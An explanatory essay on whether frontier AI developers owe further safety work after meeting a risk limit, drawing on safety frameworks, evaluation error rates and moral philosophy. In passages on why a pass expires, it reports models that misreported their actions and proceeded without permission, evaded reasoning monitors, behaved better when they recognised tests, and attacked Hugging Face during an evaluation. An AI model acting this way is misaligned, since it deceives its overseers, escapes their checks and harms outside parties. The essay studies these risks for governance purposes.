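# Whether safety obligations for AI developers diminish after a safety threshold is met

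## The question and its terms

Companies that build the most capable AI models, often called frontier developers, face a growing number of safety standards, some set by legislation and others by the companies themselves. A safety standard here means a defined requirement on risk or safeguards that a developer can meet. Until the developer meets it, the developer is usually expected to do more safety work or not release the model. For example, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its standards.

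Meeting a safety standard rarely brings the risk to zero, and the risk that remains is called residual risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use), gives the example of nuclear power. Running a plant always carries some chance of a radiological spill, so regulators, users and developers have to decide how large a chance they will tolerate. The question is whether a developer that has met that limit still has a duty to spend money on reducing the risk further.

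### An invented case

Larkfield is an invented AI developer with one model on the market. Its risk limit, the stated maximum for the probability and size of harm, is a 1% chance per year of an incident costing $100 billion. The chance for its model is 0.8%, so Larkfield has met the limit. Its engineers propose two further safety programmes. Programme A would cost $200 million a year and cut the chance to 0.5%. Programme B would cost another $200 million a year, on top of A, and cut it to 0.4%. Is Larkfield obliged to run programme A? Is it obliged to run programme B as well?

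Multiplying the yearly chance by the loss gives an expected loss, the average yearly damage over a very long run.

| Position | Yearly chance | Expected loss per year | Added cost per year | Expected loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the risk limit | 1% | $1 billion | – | – |
| Today | 0.8% | $800 million | – | – |
| With A | 0.5% | $500 million | $200 million | $300 million |
| With A and B | 0.4% | $400 million | $200 million | $100 million |

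Programme A reduces expected loss by more than it costs, and programme B reduces it by less than it costs. A developer might still have a duty to carry out B, or no duty to carry out A, because expected loss doesn't account for who suffers the damage, whether they agreed to the risk, or whether deaths can be given a dollar value.

The question concerns Larkfield's marginal obligation, which is its duty to take the next available precaution, given those it has already taken. Someone can hold that Larkfield owes the public a great deal of safety in total and still deny that it is obliged to carry out programme B.

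*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act define catastrophic risk by the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or by more than $1 billion in damage. Larkfield's incident would cost a hundred times that sum.

The numerical limit is the less realistic part of Larkfield's case. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's policy 16% for setting a risk tolerance. OpenAI had defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but had not explicitly tied its thresholds to that definition. Older industries do have numerical limits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a US aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent continued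 safe flight and landing. For AI, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives the example of a limit of 1% existential risk per company per month, assessed by third parties. Larkfield's case also assumes that the 0.8% is accurate, which real tests of a model may not justify.

### Kinds of threshold

Most thresholds for AI are set in safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking levels of dangerous ability in its models to safeguards, the technical and organisational measures that reduce a model's risk. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the first company piloted such a policy in September 2023, sixteen companies promised one at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and twelve had published theirs by December 2025. All twelve policies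 include safeguards for deployment, nine set capability thresholds, and eight state conditions under which the developer would halt development. SB 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

The word "threshold" has four meanings in this field, and developers that have reached different kinds of threshold may be in quite different positions.

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the EU AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Anyone with the training records can check the figure, often before the model exists. But it is a poor guide to danger. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry body Frontier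 Model Forum, points out that a small model may have harmful abilities and a large one only benign ones. The Forum therefore recommends using the compute threshold as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, sets two such levels. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI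 had already paused activities with Astra that did not meet its enhanced security requirements, although its assessment was still preliminary.

A risk limit is closer to what people care about because it concerns the harm itself. Koessler and colleagues call it a risk threshold. In the standard procedure they describe, the developer estimates the risk, compares it with the limit, and, if the estimate is too high, adds safeguards and estimates again. In the simplest version, the developer may choose any safeguards that lower the estimate. They object to relying on risk limits alone because nobody can yet estimate AI risks well. They recommend that companies use risk limits to help decide where to set capability thresholds, and then base most decisions on those thresholds.

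Finally, a required set of safeguards is a list of measures. An earlier version of Anthropic's framework paired each capability threshold with "Required Safeguards" that the company intended to bring risk down to acceptable levels. Larkfield might install every measure on such a list and still be above the risk limit at 1.2%, or be below it at 0.8% with one of the measures missing.

Crossing a capability threshold adds duties because it shows that the model can do something harmful that its predecessors could not, but not how well the model is protected. Meeting a risk limit or completing a required set of safeguards shows that the developer has done what the standard required, so there is at least a case that it has discharged its duty. The strength of that case depends on whether the standard is meant to state the whole duty, and some standards are not. Many industries use two limits, as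 Koessler and colleagues explain. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable. Between the two limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing so becomes grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An operator that has just got below the upper limit therefore still has duties, though different ones.

A pass also applies only to the model that was tested. If Larkfield's next model crosses a capability threshold, Larkfield must add new safeguards, and the old 0.8% figure is not evidence about the new risk.

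Larkfield's 0.8% is residual risk, counted in full. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, distinguish residual risk, the level after safeguards, from inherent risk, the level before them, and from marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with a stated baseline, such as a rival's model. Many developers rely on marginal risk instead, with differing baselines, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk across the industry may then climb without anyone detecting it. Marginal obligation concerns the next precaution and has nothing to do with rivals.

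### What "diminish" could mean

Someone who says that Larkfield's obligation diminishes below 1% could mean that it ends there. Larkfield's directors may still fund programme A, and others may admire them for it, but nobody would have grounds to complain if they declined. Philosophers call such acts supererogatory, meaning that they are good and go beyond what duty requires.

A duty can also persist but become easier to outweigh. Suppose hospitals want a new version of the model for diagnosis, and programme A would delay it by six months. If Larkfield were at 1.5%, above its limit, the hospitals' wishes would be a weak justification for skipping A. At its actual 0.8%, they might be a good one, but Larkfield would still need a justification, and wanting to keep the $200 million might not be enough.

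Or the duty could stay as strong but require less, because further spending removes less expected loss. For example, a fixed rule might require a developer to spend up to one dollar for each dollar of expected loss it can remove. That rule would require programme A but not B, regardless of the 1% limit. The result would be the same if Larkfield had started at 1.8% and its two programmes had the same costs and percentage-point effects as A and B.

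These readings give different answers if one figure changes. Suppose Larkfield has bought programme A and the chance is now 0.5%. An engineer then finds a better method, so that spending $200 million on programme B would cut the chance to 0.2%. If the duty ended at 1%, the discovery makes no difference to what Larkfield owes. If the duty became easier to outweigh, Larkfield now has a stronger reason to buy B, though a serious competing reason could still outweigh it. If the duty kept its full strength and there was simply nothing left worth buying, B is now worth buying, and the duty applies to it as firmly as it would have above the limit.

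Two similar-sounding claims lie behind these readings. One is the empirical claim of diminishing returns, that each additional dollar spent removes less risk than the last. Diminishing returns are built into Larkfield's figures, where programme A costs about $670 million per percentage point of risk removed and programme B costs $2 billion.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. In the model, safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, and every fixed addition to the stock halves the hazard, the chance of catastrophe per month, for a given level of capability and pace of development. If Larkfield's risk followed the same pattern, a first halving would take it from 0.8% to 0.4%, and an equal effort would then take it from 0.4% to 0.2%. The second reduction would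 be half as large in percentage points, even though the researchers were as good at their work as before. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces hazard, so it is unknown whether real safety work follows this pattern.

Returns to safety research might also rise for a while. Gan allows for this and cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who argues that today's models already make such research far more productive than it was a few years ago. In Gan's numerical scenario, one halving takes 2.9 months of a developer's entire computing power, but that number comes from fitting the model to forecasters' judgments, so it is weak evidence about any actual laboratory.

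Diminishing reasons is the moral claim that the same reduction in risk matters less when the risk is already low. Suppose programme B cuts the chance from 0.5% to 0.4%, and another programme cuts it from 1.5% to 1.4%. Each removes $100 million of expected loss a year, so anyone who finds the cut from 1.5% more pressing needs a further argument. One candidate is that people have a claim against exposure to risk above a certain level, which a developer satisfies by reducing the risk below that level. Studies of how productive safety research is could not establish or refute that argument, and a proof that the reasons never weaken would not show whether programme B is worth its price.

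### Moral, legal and voluntary duties

Larkfield could owe programme A in one sense of "owe" and not in another. A moral duty applies regardless of law or company policy. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders proposes that AI developers have a moral duty not to impose significant risks on others "without overwhelming evidence of net benefit". Whether a developer meets this duty depends on the size of the risk and the accompanying benefit, so Larkfield cannot satisfy it simply by pointing out that 0.8 is less than 1.

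A regulatory duty comes from legislation or a regulator, and an authority can enforce it before anyone is hurt. The EU AI Act, for instance, requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

Liability usually comes into play after harm has occurred, when an injured party sues. Its ordinary basis is tort law, the civil law of wrongful injury. Under tort law, everyone owes a general duty of reasonable care to anyone their conduct foreseeably puts at risk, according to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security. This duty does not depend on a contract. Regulations and industry standards can strongly influence how a court applies it, and legislators can change it by statute.

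A voluntary commitment is a promise the developer chose to make. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* distinguishes its own role, meeting baseline legal requirements, from that of the Preparedness Framework, which also covers practices that go beyond them. A developer can revise its voluntary commitments. OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026 as part of a tightening of its safeguards, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A voluntary commitment can also become legally enforceable, because SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish.

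Larkfield's 1% could have come from any of these places, and its origin affects what the company proves by meeting it. If Larkfield picked the number, being at 0.8% shows that the company has kept its word, but gives no reassurance to a critic who thinks the limit is too high. If a legislature picked it after public consultation, the people exposed to the risk had at least an indirect say in how much of it they would bear. The 166 experts who answered the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to define a risk limit, because doing so requires deciding how much a life is worth and how cautious to be under uncertainty, choices that companies now make implicitly each time they release a model.

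## What passing a safety standard shows about a model

The example stipulated Larkfield's 0.8% chance of a catastrophe, but a real developer never observes the true chance. It has to use test results, the experience of people who tried to misuse the model, and the opinions of its own staff to judge whether the model is within the limit. If it gets this wrong, it may think it has done its duty when it hasn't yet met the standard.

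### From test results to a judgement of risk

A developer with a typical safety framework starts by identifying a way the model could lead to disaster, such as an attacker using it to shut down a power grid. The developer works out what the model would have to be able to do for the attack to succeed, and sets that ability as a capability threshold. It then runs tests, called evaluations, to see whether the model has that ability. If the model does, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

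Deciding whether a model has reached a safety threshold takes judgement at every step. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), a model is "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal alone. Evaluators can't test a model on working power grids, so they use substitutes and then argue about what the results imply. OpenAI suspected that Astra was at this level before further evidence and evaluations led it to a firm judgement by 1 September 2026, according to its *Path to Astra*.

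A safety case sets out such judgements as a single argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* ties the claim to a given context, so a case for use by a few vetted researchers wouldn't cover a public release. Larkfield could argue that its model lacks the dangerous ability, that its safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. Capability tests support only the first of these claims. Once a model has reached the capability threshold, the developer can no longer make that claim and needs evidence about the model's safeguards or behaviour.

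None of this requires the developer to state a probability. Koessler and colleagues discuss the merits of doing so. Risk limits address harm directly and let a developer hold different dangers to the same standard. Capability thresholds set without estimating risk may allow quite different levels of danger. Larkfield's threshold for cyberattacks might allow ten times the expected harm of its threshold for biological weapons without anyone having chosen that ratio, and Larkfield would then divide its safety budget badly. Fixing a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing an unwelcome estimate, that the risk is acceptable.

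Risk is hard to estimate because there are few past AI incidents to count, the worst outcomes are rare, and nobody has all the relevant information. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments know more about who might attack and what is vulnerable. A company also has an incentive to produce a low estimate if it needs one to release its model.

Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate different steps in a risk scenario. One might estimate the chance that a group conceives of a biological attack, another the chance that it then acquires the material, and so on to the weapon's release. Suppose there are five steps, each with a 50% chance given the ones before. The chance of all five is about 3%. A single assessor who lowered every estimate to 40% would reduce the total to about 1%, though no one estimate would look dishonest.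 Assessors who see only one step can't manipulate the total so easily, but they may still all overlook the same things.

Capability thresholds avoid much of this because testers can watch a model succeed or fail at a task. The developer can be more confident of the result, but it measures the model's abilities and doesn't show how likely anyone is to be hurt.

Passing tests in separate fields also does not show that a model's total risk is acceptable. US rocket launches once had a separate risk limit of 30 in a million for each of debris, toxic release and blast. The industry later moved to one combined limit of 100 in a million, roughly the sum. Separate capability tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and self-improvement give a developer no risk figures to add, so it could pass all three without knowing whether the total is acceptable.

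### A test that is sometimes wrong

Suppose developers put 1,000 models like Larkfield's through the same test, and 20% of them are actually over the risk limit. Suppose also that 20% of the models over the limit pass, as do 95% of the models within it.

| | Models | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the limit | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| Within the limit | 800 | 760 | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |

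Of the 800 models that pass, 40 are over the limit. The test is useful, since a pass lowers the chance that a model is over the limit from 20% to 5%. But the developers of those 40 models haven't met the standard, and they have the same certificate as the developers who have.

The 5% depends on how many of the models tested were over the limit. If half of the 1,000 had been over, 100 of those would have passed along with 475 that were under, so about 17% of the passing models would be over the limit. So if models become more dangerous from one generation to the next, a pass on an unchanged test gives less reassurance each time. All these rates are invented. Measuring them for a real evaluation would require an independent way to tell which models were over the limit, and if that existed, developers would use it instead of the evaluation.

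Does Larkfield have a duty to test again after its model has passed? Suppose a second test has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent of the first test's. It would catch 32 of the 40 remaining bad models, and the share over the limit among models that passed both tests would fall to about 1%. Larkfield would have a 4% chance of learning that its model is over the limit. If such models typically carry a 3% yearly chance of the $100 billion incident, bringing one back to 0.8% reduces the expected loss by $2.2 billion a year. A 4% chance of that reduction is worth $88 million a year.

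The second test would also fail 38 of the 760 sound models, so Larkfield runs a nearly 5% risk of a needless delay. At $400 million per delay, these false alarms reduce the test's value by about $19 million. At a cost of $30 million, the test would still be worth buying before counting any repairs. It would be worth more if the missed models were far over the limit instead of slightly over, but a bare pass doesn't show which is the case.

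The calculation fails if both tests make the same mistakes, because a second test that misses the same 40 models removes none of the danger. This could happen if models recognise that they are being tested and behave better as a result. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of this evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Meeting a duty to keep testing therefore mostly means testing in a different way, for instance by watching the model in ordinary use.

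### What the published frameworks commit developers to

An outsider might hope that a developer's framework explains why passing a standard means the risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, examined twelve frameworks for this kind of information. It used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in four equally weighted groups covering how a developer identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs the process. Two researchers scored each framework on every criterion, from 0% if it didn't mention the subject to 100% if it met the highest possible standard, and two others reviewed the scores.

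Anthropic scored highest at 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. A framework that copied the best existing provision on each criterion would have scored 54%, so the shortfall can't all be due to unsolved scientific problems.

None of the frameworks stated its developer's maximum acceptable risk as a probability combined with a severity. None scored above 10% for measurable standards for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what it should refuse. None showed in advance that the safeguards required at a given capability threshold would keep residual risk below a stated maximum. A developer could therefore follow such a framework fully and still be unable to say how much risk remained.

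The scores rate documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. The criteria also give credit for having a commitment regardless of its quality, so a developer could score well with a capability threshold too high to catch anything. Scorers had to judge the difference between "partially addressed" and "moderately addressed". SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third. Anthropic replaced the assessed version of its policy in February 2026. Other raters rank the companies differently. Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, which also counts other evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

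Low scores are therefore weak evidence that any particular model is dangerous, but they are better evidence that people outside the company cannot tell from its framework how much a pass shows about a model's safety.

### The charge of false confidence

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that developers treat their measurements as facts about their models. A tester who gets a model to do something dangerous proves that the model can do it, but if the tester fails, someone else may still succeed by using a better prompt or better tools, or by training the model further. An evaluation therefore gives a lower bound on what a model can do, and a developer that reads it as an upper bound will think some dangerous models are safe.

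Collman and colleagues make the point by adding missing words to the frameworks. Google DeepMind wrote of models that pose risks of severe harm, and they change this to models that "we assess to" pose such risks. The SaferAI scores lend this some support, because five of the twelve frameworks got 0% for explaining whether their testers try as hard as a real attacker would.

Their other complaint is about dangers that nobody tests for. In the version they reviewed, Anthropic left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it didn't yet understand the risk well enough, but it also called for a compelling case that no untested threat carried substantial risk. Collman and colleagues think these positions are inconsistent, since ignorance about a danger is no reason to think it small. They add that gaps matter most against an opponent who searches for them. A defender who covers 99%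 of the ways in may stop only 1% of attacks. That is plausible for a determined hacker, who needs only one opening, but much less so for accidents, which aren't aimed at the gaps.

They want developers to estimate the total risk numerically, including the part they can't identify, and to update the estimate as they learn. Koessler and colleagues worry that a company could use such numbers to make a decision it already wanted seem plausible. The two positions are compatible if developers publish their estimates for others to challenge and don't base release decisions on the estimates alone.

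Collman and his co-authors believe that superintelligence built with today's understanding would most likely end in disaster, but the point about missed dangers doesn't depend on that belief. However, their evidence is dated. They reviewed frameworks from early 2025 and an OpenAI framework from December 2023 that the company has since replaced.

Developers reply that early standards are meant to be revised. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI likewise expects its approach to keep evolving. On this view, developers find the gaps in a standard by using it, and waiting for a complete one would leave them with none in the meantime.

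One episode from July 2026 fits the reply well. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways its pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new evaluations, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

But this way of learning requires mistakes that people can recover from, and it assumes that revisions make standards stricter. The SaferAI team found commitments that had become weaker without a clear justification. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but xAI dropped them from the final version. Grok 4, released between the two versions, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations. The developers' reply is a good argument for adopting an imperfect standard, but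 it doesn't justify treating a pass under an early version as final.

### Why a pass expires

A correct pass applies only to the model tested, and even for that model it can stop being valid if the safeguards or the users change. A newer model can be worse than its predecessor. For example, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision. She said the new model was less honest about which actions it had taken and more likely to continue without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools that might be unsafe.

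OpenAI would have missed this problem if it had relied on the older model's results instead of testing the newer one. The case also suggests that evaluations have some value, because internal tests stopped a release, but it can't show how many faults such tests miss. OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further, which would produce another model to test.

A model that has met a safety standard can stop meeting it because its use changes, even if the model stays the same. GPT-6.1 Terra, which OpenAI released in October 2026, is at the Critical level in cybersecurity. It keeps the protections built for GPT-6 Astra but is priced at a tenth as much per token. Suppose those protections stop 99 of every 100 harmful requests. With 1,000 such requests a year, 10 get through. If the lower price brings 10,000, 100 get through, even though the safeguards work as well as before. Attackers may also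 find better tools, or the cost of misusing a model may fall. Ten of the twelve frameworks in the SaferAI assessment scored 10% or less for tracking such changes outside the company.

Safeguards can weaken as well. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which reports the company's testing of that model, includes new assessments of biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities. According to the passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI found that resistance to jailbreaks had declined, and it adjusted when the models refuse requests. It also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra, in some tests, at evading monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Most alignment scores were similar to the older model's. Thezvi takes that as a sign that alignment has worsened, reasoning that evaluations become more misleading as models improve. This is an inference, and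 the scores would look the same if alignment had not changed.

By rough arithmetic, a pass can lose its value within months. If new uses and weakened safeguards push 2% of the sound models over the limit each month, the share of passing models over the limit rises from 5% to about 11% after three months. During the ninth month it passes 20%, the share before testing. Naver, a South Korean company, is among the few developers to have set a schedule for repeating evaluations, every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored 10% or less for how often they required evaluations.

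Another weakness of a single check before release is that a model can do harm before then. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation meant to measure cybersecurity dangers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that the company then paused some reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones.

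In September, OpenAI proposed that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that several senior managers would review each safety case, that any one of them should be able to veto the run, and that OpenAI had begun to follow the recommendations. The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. In November, OpenAI described separate protections for research, internal use and public release. A model that meets all these requirements has passed several checks, each for a different activity.

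OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposed industry-wide standards. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models were about to exceed a set level of capability, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more dangerous without reaching the next level. The perplexity values OpenAI published come from its internal code, and InfoCom adds that outsiders can't verify them.

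### Finding out and going further

Suppose Larkfield's directors believe their duty is only to keep the chance of the incident below 1%. They can refuse programme A on that ground, but they still have to retest, because they can't keep the chance below 1% without finding out whether it still is. The $30 million for a second test is therefore part of the cost of meeting the standard. A duty to exceed the standard would need a separate justification.

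Much of what a developer spends on safety after first meeting a standard goes toward continuing to meet it. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that developing and testing its models internally was becoming more dangerous and that "our standards for monitoring, alignment, and security must stay ahead of those risks." Its expanded monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing used by the work it monitored. If models become more dangerous and the extra monitoring only keeps the risk at its earlier level, the company has spent much more on safety without exceeding the standard.

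Where the standard is a list of required safeguards, Larkfield can check most of the items directly, so a false pass is less likely. The main uncertainty is then whether the list is good enough. A developer may meet the standard and also discover that it doesn't work. Further testing can't settle whether that developer must then do more than the standard requires.

The duty to find out also has limits. No series of tests can reduce the 5% to zero, and a test is pointless if Larkfield would act the same way whatever the result. At some point, Larkfield does better to build a safety margin than to test again. Suppose its engineers trust their estimate of 0.8% only to within a factor of two, so the true chance could be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%. Programme A would lower the estimate to 0.5% and the top of the range to 1%. Directors who accept no duty to do more than meet the limit could still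 be obliged to carry out programme A, because without it they can't be confident of meeting the limit. They would have no such reason to buy programme B.

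## Whether moral reasons weaken once enough has been done

Suppose the yearly chance of the incident really is 0.8%, and Larkfield has tested its model so thoroughly that nobody doubts this figure. Larkfield's directors say the company has done enough. Philosophers have developed several accounts of what "enough" could mean, mostly in work on poverty, charity and rescue, and the directors would be right under some of them.

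Three smaller precautions help distinguish the accounts. Any one of them would cut the chance from 0.8% to 0.7%, reducing the expected loss by $100 million a year. Changing a setting in the model's software costs nothing, adding a filter to its answers costs $1 million a year, and moving every customer onto isolated hardware costs $10 billion a year.

### Having enough

Harry Frankfurt argued against economic equality in 1987. He wrote that what matters morally is for each person to have enough, and that if everyone did, it would not matter whether some had more than others. He thought a person has enough money when it is reasonable for them to be content with having no more. Philosophers now call this view sufficientarianism. Its positive thesis is that it is important for people to live above some threshold, and its negative thesis is that principles such as equality no longer apply to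 people above it.

In *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, Crisp (2003) shares the doubt about equality but also rejects its main rival, the priority view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is. That view gives a millionaire priority over a billionaire, though neither lacks anything important. Crisp instead sets a threshold at the point where an impartial spectator would stop feeling compassion. Nobody above the threshold gets priority, while people below it get absolute priority, with more weight for those who are worse off, for larger groups and for larger benefits.

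Larkfield's directors could adapt this to argue that the company may stop. They would claim that people exposed to a risk below 1% have enough safety, that reasons to protect people lose their priority once those people have enough, and that a reason without priority creates no duty.

Neither Frankfurt nor Crisp claims that a reason without priority creates no duty. Frankfurt denied that inequality matters among people who have enough, which leaves open whether giving them all more would be good. Crisp's principle determines who has priority when people compete for a benefit, and people above the threshold can still benefit.

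*Sufficiency or Priority?* sets out a weaker version of sufficientarianism that makes this explicit. The extra weight for badly off people shrinks steadily to zero as they approach the threshold, but at every level it is better to give larger benefits and to help more people. Suppose Larkfield applied this to risk by counting each dollar of expected loss removed as 1 + 4(*r* − 1) dollars, where *r* is the yearly chance in per cent and the 4 is arbitrary. Once *r* is 1 or less, each dollar would count as one dollar. A dollar counts as $3 at a chance of 1.5% and as $2.60 at 1.4%, so a cut from 1.5% to 1.4% counts as $280 million instead of $100 million and would justify a programme costing $200 million. Programme B, which cuts the chance from 0.5% to 0.4%, counts as only $100 million and would not justify that cost.

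This supports the intuition that the cut from 1.5% is more pressing, but it doesn't give the directors grounds to refuse programme A, which still removes $300 million at a cost of $200 million. If Larkfield has a duty to take precautions that are worth their cost, that duty is weaker below the limit but still strong enough to require A.

Liam Shields defends a version in which the reasons for benefiting people change once those people pass the threshold. The reasons may differ in kind, or they may lose weight at a different rate as people become better off. For instance, people below the threshold might have a right to protection, while others have only a general reason to benefit people above it. As *Why not More Equality?* explains, Shields rejects the negative thesis, so sufficiency is only part of his view and a second principle has to cover people above the threshold. That principle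 could be egalitarian, utilitarian, or a form of the priority view. If it were utilitarian, Larkfield would buy A and not B. The article also distinguishes being agnostic about what happens above the threshold from being indifferent to it. A company that cites a safety limit as proof that it owes nothing more may be assuming that the people who set the limit were indifferent to further safety, when they were agnostic about it.

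### From being well off to being safe

The directors also claimed that people are safe enough if the risk to them is below 1%. Frankfurt and Crisp were writing about how well people's lives go, and a life can be going very well even when a catastrophe is about to happen.

Suppose the incident would leave 100,000 people dead or destitute. An annual risk of 0.8% would then mean an average of 800 victims a year, and 0.7% would mean 700. The extra 100 people would fall far below the level of wellbeing at which compassion starts to apply, so a threshold for how well lives go gives Larkfield a strong reason to install the filter even though it has met its risk limit. Crisp gives absolute priority to people below the threshold, so his view would even favour the isolated hardware, unless paying for it pushed other people below the threshold.

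The directors' conclusion follows only if the threshold applies to the risk itself, as if a person could have enough safety in the way she can have enough money. This view has some merit, since people cross roads every day and are reasonably content with the danger. But their contentment often depends on what it would take to reduce the danger. Someone who accepts a 0.8% chance of disaster because lowering it would cost a fortune has good reason to stop accepting it when she learns that Larkfield could lower it by changing a setting. Safety also differs from money because a disaster is just as bad for its victims even if it was unlikely, while more money does little for someone who already has plenty.

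A person's safety also depends on her total exposure to risk. If ten developers each run an independent 0.8% annual chance of such an incident, the chance of at least one in a year is about 7.7%, even though every developer has met a 1% limit.

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, lists what goes wrong when people exclude small risks from consideration. They become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a much worse one with the same chance. They also won't take any bet on the excluded possibility, because they have given it a probability of zero. If Larkfield treated every chance below 1% this way, it would see no reason to change the free setting. It would also turn down an insurance policy that cost $1 and paid $100 billion after an incident.

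Larkfield could accept a limit and still keep the 0.8% in all its calculations, denying only that it has a duty to reduce it. But then the directors need another explanation for why the duty stops.

### Results that are good enough

They could consider what Larkfield can be morally required to do instead of how safe people are. Under standard consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, an act is wrong if a better one was available. Few people could live up to that. Michael Slote proposed satisficing consequentialism, under which an act is permissible if its results are good enough. He compared this to ordinary prudence, where someone selling a house can sensibly accept a good price without holding out for the highest.

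"Good enough" could mean an absolute level or a share of the best result available. If it means an absolute level of 1%, Larkfield may stop at 0.8%. A and B together would cut the chance by 0.4 percentage points. If "good enough" means at least half of that reduction, Larkfield would fall short by doing neither, even though it is below the 1% limit. Running A alone would be enough, because it cuts the chance by 0.3 points.

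Ben Bradley objects that satisficing allows someone to choose a worse result when a better one requires no sacrifice. Larkfield could leave the free setting as it is. If an engineer had already changed it, a director could change it back for no reason, since the chance would still be below the limit. Bradley calls this the gratuitous prevention of goodness. He thinks satisficing is worth considering only if some version rules this out and satisficers can show that it solves a real problem.

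In Richard Chappell's version, the threshold is a limit on how much willpower morality can require, but people must still do at least as much good as they could with the effort they are actually making. Larkfield therefore has to change the setting, because that takes no extra effort. Critics reply that this view demands too much, since it would require every act beyond duty to be efficient.

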